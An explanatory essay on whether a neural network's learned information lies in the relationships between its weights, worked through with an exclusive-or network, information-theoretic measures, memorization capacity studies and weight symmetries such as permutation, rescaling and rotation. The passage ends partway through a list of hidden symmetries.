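# Whether a neural network's information lies in the relationships between its weights, and how far what those relationships compute can be bounded

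## Weights, functions and the two questions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, nearly identical computing steps. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. It computes the output through many multiplications and additions, and the multipliers are called the network's weights. In a working system, a training procedure rather than a person sets the weights. It starts from roughly random values and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are right. The number of weights ranges from a few dozen in a toy network to hundreds of billions in a large language model.

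People who work with neural networks often say that what a network has learned lies in the relationships between its weights, not in any single weight. The claim is decades old, and it could be trivially true, interestingly true or false, depending on what "lies in" means. It also raises a second question, about how much weights can compute in combination and whether anyone can prove a limit.

### The parts of a network

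The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, plus a bias that does not depend on the input: z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b. It then passes z through a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes as perhaps the most common. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The textbook draws the bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so it makes sense to count biases among the weights.

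Without the bend at zero, a tall stack of neurons could do no more than a single one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of a network is its number of hidden layers plus one, because the output layer is counted and the input is not. If every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, a layer of m neurons with n inputs has nm connection weights and m biases. A neuron's activation is its output for a particular input, so it varies with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

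Large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to it. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token. Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares the vectors at different positions to compute how much each token should count, then adds a mix of information from the tokens, in those proportions, to the stream. A feedforward layer handles one token at a time and is a small network of the kind just described, with a hidden layer of its own. The attention head uses fixed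 weights to compute the proportions afresh for each input, so the strength of one token's influence on another is not itself a weight.

### A network for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. It matters in the history of the field because the perceptron, an early kind of artificial neuron, cannot compute it with any choice of weights. A perceptron outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero and 0 if not. To compute exclusive-or, it would need b ≤ 0 for the input (0, 0), w1 + b > 0 for (1, 0), w2 + b > 0 for (0, 1), and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 for (1, 1). Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b. Since −b is at least zero, this contradicts the condition for (1, 1). Minsky and Papert published the result in 1969.

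Two hidden neurons remove the obstacle. Jurafsky and Martin work through a network taken from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, and a slightly simplified version of it looks like this:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron outputs the number of inputs that are 1. The second outputs 0 unless both inputs are 1. Subtracting the second neuron's output twice from the first's lowers the answer for (1, 1) from 2 to 0.

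The whole network is nine numbers: four input weights of 1, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. No single one of them encodes "exclusive-or". Changing the output weight of −2 to −1 gives outputs of 0, 1, 1, 1, which is ordinary "or". But the −2 produces exclusive-or only because the second neuron's bias is −1. If that bias were −2, the second neuron would output zero on all four inputs, and the network would count the 1s in the input, giving 0, 1, 1, 2. The four input weights don't encode exclusive-or either, since the same hidden layer gives "and" when the output weights are 0 and 1.

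A single weight can still be informative. Someone who already has the other eight numbers can tell from the ninth exactly which function the network computes, while someone who has only the ninth can tell very little. How much a weight reveals therefore depends on what else is known, and a serious version of the claim needs a definition of information that accounts for this.

The network also computes more than exclusive-or, because its inputs can be any real numbers. Its output depends only on their sum s. The output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1. This function matches exclusive-or at the four points where each input is 0 or 1. The weights above come from a textbook, not from training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that infinitely many settings would work even for "and" and "or", so there is no reason to expect a training run that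 succeeded on exclusive-or to arrive at these nine numbers.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that modelled memory and perception with networks of simple units. Its best-known text, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart, McClelland and the PDP Research Group, 1986), adopted the constraint that "all the knowledge is in the connections". It contrasted this with the ordinary computer, which stores a fact as the state of a memory location and fetches a copy when a program needs it. In the book's models, the states of the units held only what was active at the moment, so anything lasting had to be in the connection strengths, and using it meant running the network.

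That claim contrasts weights with activations, and does not imply that the knowledge is spread over many weights. One of the group's own models, a network for recalling facts about the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, had a separate unit for each person. All its knowledge was in the connections, but each person had their own unit, so the connections for a given person were easy to find. Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues treated this as a special case, and explored the alternative in which the knowledge of any one item is distributed over connections that also serve other items.

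Their simplest example of the distributed kind is small enough to check by hand. Four units represent the sight of an object and four represent its smell, with sixteen weights between them and no hidden layer or ReLU. The sight of a rose is the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) and its smell is (−1, −1, 1, 1). For the sight to produce the smell, each weight is set to a quarter of the product of the activations of the two units it connects, so every weight is 0.25 or −0.25. A steak has different patterns, and the same rule gives another sixteen weights for it. When the two sets are added together, weight by weight, the resulting network still turns each sight into the right smell. This works because the two visual patterns are uncorrelated, so the weights for one object contribute nothing when the other appears.

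Eight of the sixteen summed weights are 0.5 or −0.5, and the other eight are exactly zero. Each zero is the sum of 0.25 for one object and −0.25 for the other, so both memories used that connection. In a later chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart concluded more generally that each connection strength helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where a particular memory is.

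But subtracting the sixteen rose weights from the total leaves the steak memory intact. Although no single weight contains the rose memory, it is still a definite list of sixteen numbers that can be added or removed. Saying that a memory is not in any one weight is therefore different from saying that it is not in any separable part, and the philosophical argument that followed depended on the second claim.

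Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network on sixteen propositions, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 73 weights if it was fully connected and had a bias on each hidden and output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Yet Ramsey and colleagues could find no distinct part of it that stood for any one proposition. Every answer depended on many weights, each of which also affected many other answers. When they trained a second network with one proposition added ("Fish have eggs"), its weights differed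 from the first network's in many places, and no pattern in the differences identified the added proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues challenged the everyday notion of belief, which allows a person to forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else, or to act on one belief while another plays no part. They argued that if human memory works like their network, nothing in the head fits this description and there are no beliefs in the everyday sense. They declined to say whether human memory does work that way.

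Philosophers have mostly attacked the step from the network to belief. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that everyday psychology places no real constraints on how the machinery is built. Chalmers thinks propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, can exist in systems not built around them, with lasting beliefs encoded in a network's weights and momentary judgments in its activations. But the step before that matters more for the question of where a network's information is. Ramsey and colleagues concluded from looking at how the network computes that no part of it stands for a single proposition. They conceded that a hidden encoding, with a discrete part for each proposition, might exist, that they were nowhere near proving it could not, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They put the burden on the critic to show that such an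 encoding was likely. That was fair in 1990, since nobody had good tools for looking.

### Three versions of the claim

"The information is in the relationships" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The strong version is that no single weight carries any information about the network's function. One weight whose value alone narrowed down what the network computes would refute it.

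In the moderate version, single weights may carry some information, but weights carry most of it jointly. This is closer to what the connectionists had in mind but harder to test, because "most" requires a way to measure the information in one weight and the extra information in two weights taken together.

The methodological version is that anyone who wants to understand a network should work with units larger than a weight. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give the usual reason in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observe that the weights and elementary operations describe a trained network completely, yet neither they nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog. This version could be true even if the strong and moderate ones were false, because every weight might be informative by itself and there might still be far too many of them to read.

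The relational view could also fail because a single weight may be a fine unit of explanation once the activations it connects are well described. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's variables. An instruction that adds 5 to x is meaningless to someone who does not know what x is, and a weight likewise makes sense only once the activations at its two ends do. This dependence favours the relational view, but Olah adds that if the activations could be broken up into features a person understands, each weight could be considered independently, as a link between two features.

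### Two readings of "bounded"

The second question, how far what the weights compute can be bounded, also has two readings. One is which functions an architecture, the layout of neurons and connections without specific weights, could compute with any choice of weights. The other is what a particular trained network, whose weights are fixed, computes and what can be guaranteed about it.

The exclusive-or example has a limit of each sort. A single perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, and because this is a limit on the architecture, it holds before training starts and no amount of data can remove it. The output y of the two-neuron network never exceeds 1 for any real inputs, but this limit depends on the nine weights listed earlier. Doubling the two output weights raises the bound to 2 without changing the architecture.

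A limit on an architecture applies to every network trained in it. But if a trained network fails at a task, the architecture may be incapable of it, or training may have missed weights that would work. Textbooks sometimes blur this distinction. Jurafsky and Martin write that a network with one hidden layer "can be shown to learn any function", but the theorems behind such statements concern which weights exist, not whether a training procedure will find them.

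The network that Ramsey and colleagues built shows how differently the two readings have to be investigated. To learn what it does with "Cats have legs", they typed in the code for the sentence and looked at the output. To learn whether four hidden units could store any pattern of true and false over the same sixteen propositions, they would have had to account for 65,536 possible patterns. They would have had to show either that suitable weights exist for every pattern or that, for at least one pattern, no setting of the 73 numbers works.

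## What it means for weights to hold information

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about something that could turn out in several ways is its entropy, H: 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes, 2 bits for four. The information that X gives about Y is the entropy of Y minus whatever entropy remains for someone who knows X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

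This formula gives zero for a single trained network, because the network's weights are fixed numbers and there is no uncertainty about them to reduce. A useful definition therefore has to specify what other values the weights could have had, or what data they could have come from. Existing definitions specify this in different ways, so they give different results for single weights.

### Bits for writing the weights down

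In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, measured the information in weights by the length of a message. A sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the correction that each of the network's outputs needs:

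total description length = bits for the weights + bits for the errors

A more complicated network makes smaller errors, but its weights take more bits to describe. The best network minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe its weights and its errors. Hinton and van Camp argued that networks generalize well when their weights contain much less information than the training outputs do.

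The cost of a weight depends on a distribution P, agreed beforehand, of how likely each value is. A value with probability p takes −log2 p bits. If P is a bell curve centred on zero and the sender rounds every weight to the same fine precision, the cost of a weight grows with its square. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", since a network may work just as well with some of its weights only roughly right. They replaced each weight by a bell curve Q, with a mean and a spread of its own, and charged

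G(P, Q) = ∫ Q(w) log [Q(w) / P(w)] dw

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q becomes narrower or moves away from the centre of P. The justification is that the receiver can recover some of the bits used to send the weights. The sender uses random bits to pick one exact value from Q and sends it at full precision, which takes many bits. But the receiver, who now has the correct outputs, can rerun the training, work out Q and recover the random bits, so those bits count as a second message sent at no extra length.

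Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 1 that tolerates a standard deviation of 0.1 holds 3.3 bits of information. If it tolerates a standard deviation of 1, it holds 0.7 bits. A weight whose value makes no difference can keep P as its distribution, so it holds 0 bits.

Every weight then has its own number of bits, but the number depends on the other weights. In the exclusive-or network, the output weight of −2 has to be close to −2 as long as the second hidden neuron's bias is −1. If that bias is −2, the neuron outputs zero on all four inputs, so that output weight could take any value and would need no bits.

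The total information is a sum over the weights because Hinton and van Camp restricted themselves to distributions in which each weight varies independently. We therefore can't use that sum to tell whether weights hold information jointly.

### How much noise the weights tolerate

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, turned the same idea into a more general definition. Their starting point is that a weight is informative to the extent that disturbing it raises the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a dataset D they choose a distribution P before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards, and define

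C = (average loss on D when the weights are drawn from Q) + β × KL(Q ‖ P)

The number β sets how much each bit of information adds to C. The Q that minimizes C is broad when β is large, which makes the weights noisy, and narrow when β is small. For this Q, KL(Q ‖ P) is the information in the weights at level β. The same KL term appears in a proved upper bound on a network's error on new data, and reducing it reduces that bound if the training loss stays the same.

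Achille and colleagues care less about any single value of the information than about how it changes with β. They note that with millions of weights, the description of the weights is usually far longer than the training labels it is supposed to compress.

They also stress that P and Q are arbitrary, and liken choosing them to choosing a unit. But changing P and Q does more than rescale the result by a constant factor. If P is the average of Q over all the datasets the network might have met, the expected information equals I(w; D), the mutual information between weights and dataset. Achille and Soatto had controlled that quantity in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) by injecting noise into the weights. If P and Q are normal distributions, the result depends instead on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. In a toy model with one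 parameter, the curvature-based figure was an upper bound on the mutual information, but exceeded it by orders of magnitude.

The curvature version is more instructive about single weights. Its main term is ½ log |H + cI|, where H here is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (not entropy), I is the identity matrix, c is a constant that depends on β and P, and the bars denote a determinant. Because the determinant depends on the whole matrix, the term splits into one term per weight only if all the off-diagonal entries are zero, meaning no weight's effect on the loss depends on another's.

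Suppose a network computes f(x) = (w1 + w2)x and is trained to output 2x, with both weights at 1. Changing either weight alone to 1.1 produces an error, but changing w1 to 1.1 and w2 to 0.9 leaves the output the same, because only the sum has to be precise. Someone who adds noise to one weight at a time and then adds up the results counts this one requirement twice.

### Bits per parameter

Storage experiments ask how much data a network can hold. The experimenters generate the data at random, so they know exactly how many bits it contains and the network has no pattern to exploit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, wrote the facts out as English biographies, and trained transformers on them. Their main results are for a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They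 computed

bits per parameter = [N log2(N0 / e^p1) + N log2(S0 / e^p2)] / number of weights

Here N is the number of people, N0 the number of possible names (160 million) and S0 the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses p1 and p2 measure the trained network's remaining uncertainty about names and attributes, so a network that has learned nothing scores zero. For a network that has learned a million people perfectly, each person contributes about 55 bits, with 47.6 for the attributes and 7.3 for the name.

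The networks had between 1 million and 500 million weights. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, regardless of depth and width. With 100 repetitions, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

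In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits per string. They measured memorization as the entropy of the dataset minus the length of the shortest code for it that the trained network's predictions allow. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the network's capacity. The average was 3.51 for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the bits used for each weight raised the measured capacity by less than a tenth. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the weights that would store the most.

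Experiments from 2026 have widened the range of estimates. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer transformers trained on random labels, and got 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks on random 100-bit sequences, counted a sequence as memorized once the network predicted 90% of it correctly, and got 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter. These numbers come from different tasks, training schedules and counting rules, so there is little reason to treat any of them as a universal constant.

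Estimates of bits per weight also depend on which weights are counted. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts, and searched much harder than earlier studies for good training settings. The width they needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the attention and feedforward layers had 4,617 weights in total. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so if those layers alone stored them, each weight would have to hold around 150 bits, several times what a 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table explains the discrepancy, because it gives each entity its own row of weights and made up 99% of the network. With every weight included, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger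 datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

An average of this kind is good enough for some purposes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for instance, uses factual capacity to estimate the size of language models whose makers don't publish it. But the average can't locate information in single weights. It would be 2 bits whether every weight stored 2 bits of its own or no weight revealed anything without the others.

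A simple cipher shows that information can lie in the relationship between two files without being in either file alone. Suppose we toss a coin for each bit of a random 1,000-bit message and flip the bit if the coin lands heads. We save the coin tosses in one file and the altered message in another. Together, the files hold 1,000 bits of message in 2,000 bits of space, an average of half a bit per stored bit. Yet either file by itself contains no information about the message.

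Some storage experiments locate information, but only in large groups of weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on one set of sequences and then on another, and it forgot the first set. When they restored the old feedforward weights and kept the new attention weights, the network recalled the first set at better than chance, so at least part of the memory was in the feedforward weights. In other transformers, attention weights can store facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feedforward layers and still measured about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 repetitions.

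### Synergy between weights

The cipher is a case of what information theorists call synergy: two sources give information together that neither gives alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate it from the rest, which they called partial information decomposition. For two weights a and b and the function f that the network computes, the decomposition is

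I(f; a) = unique to a + redundant

I(f; b) = unique to b + redundant

I(f; a, b) = unique to a + unique to b + redundant + synergy

Redundant information is what either weight would reveal by itself. The synergy term is relational information, in the sense of information about the function that the weights carry jointly and none carries alone.

As an example, two networks each have two weights, a and b, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. One network multiplies its input by both weights. The other does the same but applies a ReLU between the two multiplications.

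| a | b | abx | b ReLU(ax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | x | x for positive x, otherwise 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −x | −x for positive x, otherwise 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −x | −x for negative x, otherwise 0 |
| −1 | −1 | x | x for negative x, otherwise 0 |

The product network computes either x or −x with equal probability, so learning which one it computes gives 1 bit. Knowing only that a is +1 doesn't help, because the function still depends on b, and knowing only b doesn't help either. Each weight alone therefore carries 0 bits about the function, while the pair carries 1. This is exclusive-or, Williams and Beer's standard example of pure synergy, with signs in place of zeros and ones.

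The ReLU network computes four different functions, so there are 2 bits to learn. The value of a determines whether the output is nonzero for positive or negative inputs, and b determines whether that output is positive or negative. Knowing either weight alone narrows the four possibilities to two, so each carries 1 bit.

The strong version of the relational claim, that no single weight carries any information about the function, therefore holds for the product network but fails for the ReLU network because of its one nonlinearity.

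Researchers disagree about how much of the ReLU network's information is synergy, because they define redundancy differently. The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so one of the terms needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least information that either source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that if the outcome is a copy of two independent bits, this definition gives 1 bit of redundancy between them, although they have nothing in common. The ReLU network is such a case, since its function reveals both a and b. With 1 bit of redundancy, the equations give 1 bit of synergy and no unique information in either weight, even though the two weights do separate jobs. Harder and colleagues proposed that for a copy, the redundancy should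 equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here. Each weight then has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no synergy.

In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus. Some of the properties that theorists want from a measure contradict each other. Whether weights carry most of their information jointly, as the moderate version of the relational claim holds, can therefore depend on the measure used.

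Ordinary mutual information avoids the dispute. In both networks, someone who already knows b learns 1 bit about the function from a. Someone who doesn't know b learns 0 bits from a in the product network and 1 bit in the ReLU network. Knowing b therefore increases the information gained from a by 1 bit in the product network and 0 in the ReLU network. This increase equals synergy minus redundancy under every version of the decomposition. In the product network, neither weight carries any information alone, so in any version without negative terms the unique and redundant parts are zero and the whole bit is synergy.

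Even for the product network, with its architecture unchanged, the answer depends on which set of networks is being compared. Suppose a and b are each 1 or 2 instead of +1 or −1. The possible functions are now x, 2x (in two ways) and 4x, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Once a is known, two functions remain possible, with an entropy of 1 bit, so a alone carries half a bit.

Partial knowledge of one weight similarly affects how much information the other carries. In the example with weights of +1 and −1, if a is +1 in 90% of the networks, then b alone carries 0.53 bits about the function, because a positive b now usually means f(x) = x. As the probability that a is +1 rises from 50% to 100%, the information in b rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though b's two values remain equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly observe that a designer could build any one fixed dataset into a network's architecture,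 and the network would then reproduce it without any trained weights. The weights can carry information about the dataset only if more than one dataset is possible.

None of this scales well to real networks. The decomposition has 4 terms for two weights, 18 for three and 166 for four, and about 3 × 10^41 for the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network. Even the simpler quantity I(f; a) requires a collection of networks in which a can be identified as the same weight every time. Separately trained networks may not meet this condition, because swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged.

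## Different weights that compute the same function

Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights is an example of a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the output exactly as it was for every possible input. Symmetries are the basis of the most direct mathematical argument that a network's information is relational:

1. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function.
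2. If some quantity differs between two of these settings, the function does not depend on its value.
3. The function therefore depends only on what all the settings have in common.
4. What they have in common is always a combination of weights, never a single weight.

In *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of online notes, the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the first three steps in statistical terms. The weights are only "partially identified", so the most anyone could learn from inputs and outputs is the set of weight settings that would produce them. This is hard to dispute. Whether anything about a single weight stays the same under every symmetry is a separate mathematical question, and the answer depends on the architecture.

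### Permutation and rescaling

In the exclusive-or network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2h2, listing h2 before h1 is a permutation. A less obvious symmetry multiplies h1's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10:

h1 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 0.1h1 − 2h2

The new h1 is always ten times the old one, and the outgoing weight of 0.1 cancels that factor. This works because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. It fails for negative c, which would make the neuron active on the wrong inputs. Rescaling h2 in the same way requires multiplying its bias by ten too, which gives incoming weights of 10, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of −0.2.

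Since c can be any positive number, h1's incoming weights could be a millionth or a million, so we can't learn anything about the function from their size alone. Rescaling doesn't change the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, or the ratio of h2's bias to its incoming weights, which determines where the output bends.

A symmetry has to preserve the output on all real inputs, not just the four that define exclusive-or. The network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) has the same architecture as the original and also gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on those four. But at (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 0, while the original outputs 1, so no series of swaps and rescalings turns one network into the other. Far more settings of the weights are therefore equivalent on the four binary inputs than on all real inputs.

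### The path formula

For any particular input, we can replace ReLU(z) by az, where a is 1 if z is positive, which makes the neuron active, and 0 if it is not. In the exclusive-or network, this gives

y = a1(x1 + x2) − 2a2(x1 + x2 − 1)

and multiplying out the brackets leaves one term for every route through the network:

y = a1x1 + a1x2 − 2a2x1 − 2a2x2 + 2a2

The same expansion works at any depth. A path starts at an input or a bias and follows one connection per layer until it reaches the output. Its path product is the product of the weights along the way, including the bias if it starts at one. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, use the general formula to prove a lower bound on network size:

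output = sum over active paths of (path product × starting value)

A path is active if every neuron on it is active. The starting value is the value of the input, or 1 for a bias. On the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons are active, and the paths with nonzero products are:

| Path | Path product | Starting value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 → h1 → y | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
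| x1 → h2 → y | 1 × (−2) | 1 | −2 |
| x2 → h2 → y | 1 × (−2) | 1 | −2 |
| bias of h2 → y | −1 × (−2) | 1 | 2 |

The total is 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0, as it should be.

The formula shows why rescaling doesn't change the function. Each path through a rescaled neuron gains a factor of 10 on the way in and 1/10 on the way out, so its product stays the same. Rescaling also doesn't change whether the neuron is active, because it multiplies the neuron's weighted sum by a positive number.

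The function depends on which paths are active as well as on the path products, and the products don't determine which paths are active. For example, the two-weight network b × ReLU(ax) has a path product of 1 whether both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it computes ReLU(x) in the first case and −ReLU(−x) in the second.

Positive rescaling cannot change a weight's sign or make a zero weight nonzero, and it leaves the output bias unchanged. So if permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries, single weights keep some information about the function.

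Some networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), reports theorems that, under certain conditions, permutations and these sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks. Under those conditions, the function determines the size of each weight but not its sign. Rescaling in a ReLU network instead changes the sizes of weights and preserves their signs.

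### Rotations in a transformer

Transformers have symmetries that preserve neither. Write r for a token's vector of d numbers in the residual stream, and let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ, and every matrix V that writes to it by RV. The stream then holds Rr instead of r, and each reading matrix computes

WRᵀRr = Wr

which is what it computed before. The embedding table, which writes the first vector for each token, and the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, have to change in the same way.

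Suppose a two-dimensional stream is (3, 4) and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 0), so it receives 3. One rotation turns the stream into (5, 0) and the weights into (0.6, −0.8). The neuron still receives 3, because 0.6 × 5 = 3, but its second weight has changed from 0 to −0.8, and a different rotation would have made that weight positive. Rotation preserves the length of the weight vector but hardly anything about its individual entries.

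Normalization limits which rotations leave the function unchanged. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, often by dividing by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change that number, but any learned multipliers on single coordinates must first be merged into the matrices that follow. Layer normalization, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, so the rotation must not move the vector whose entries are all 1. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore allows rotations in one dimension fewer than the stream has, and requires the same rotation in every layer because all the layers share the stream.

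Engineers use this freedom. SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models, rotates the stream to concentrate most of its variation in some coordinates, then deletes others. QuaRot, a method for storing and running models with fewer bits, uses rotation to spread unusually large values over many coordinates, so that rounding does less damage.

Attention heads have further symmetries. The proportions in which a head mixes tokens depend on its query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M leaves that product unchanged. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head moves, have the same kind of symmetry. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product W_V W_O can be identified from attention outputs. *Equivariant Neural Functional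 Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that the only symmetries of multi-head attention are these changes of basis and reorderings of the heads.

M doesn't have to be a rotation, and each head can have a different M. But many current models encode a token's position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on the position, so M has to be compatible with those rotations. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), this restricts the query–key symmetry, but one can still multiply a head's queries by a constant and divide its keys by the same constant. The value–output symmetry is unaffected.

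For the matrices inside attention heads, the claim that only combinations of weights matter is nearly true. Any single nonzero entry of a value matrix could take any other value, including zero, and the head could still compute the same function if other entries in the value and output matrices changed to compensate.

### When the function determines the weights

Symmetries show that a network's function doesn't fully determine its weights. Several groups of mathematicians have studied how much the function does determine. They call a ReLU network identifiable if every other network with the same architecture and the same function is a permuted and rescaled copy of it.

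The exclusive-or network is identifiable up to rescaling and the order of its neurons. Its output bends along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, so each hidden neuron must produce one of these bends. The slope increases by 1 at the first line and decreases by 2 at the second, which fixes the products of incoming and outgoing weights up to sign. A neuron active on the other side of its line could produce the same bend, but then the output would no longer be flat where x1 + x2 is negative.

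The same idea works for deeper networks. A neuron's boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches on or off, and the network's output usually has a fold there. Neurons in the first hidden layer have flat boundaries. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, and the angle of the bend reveals the weight between the two. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the boundaries determine the architecture and hidden weights of almost all networks in which the boundaries of connected neurons intersect and neighbouring regions compute different linear functions. Their algorithm, which finds the boundaries by querying the network, recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

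In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) addressed the case where a late neuron produces a flat fold that looks like an early neuron's. They built a network in which a chain of later folds depends on each first-layer fold. A neuron in the last hidden layer has no later neurons to bend at its fold, so the chain shows which layer the fold came from. For architectures whose layers never get wider, they proved that at least one setting of the weights is identifiable among nearly all others. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide. They also proved that the identifiable settings in each such architecture include an open set, so a setting in that set stays identifiable after any small enough change to its weights.

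In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define the functional dimension as the number of independent ways in which tiny changes to the weights can change the function. This number can vary between settings of the same network. Their example has one input, two hidden neurons, a ReLU on the output and seven weights. At some settings, two bend points, two slopes and a vertical offset describe the function, so the functional dimension is 5. The other two directions rescale the two hidden neurons and leave the function unchanged. At other settings, the output ReLU removes the first hidden neuron's entire effect, leaving a function with only one bend point and one slope. The functional dimension is then 2, and five of the seven directions make no difference.

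The lost directions beyond rescaling are hidden symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which they can arise:

- A neuron is never active, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, so the weight between them is irrelevant.
- A later neuron outputs zero wherever some earlier weights would have mattered.
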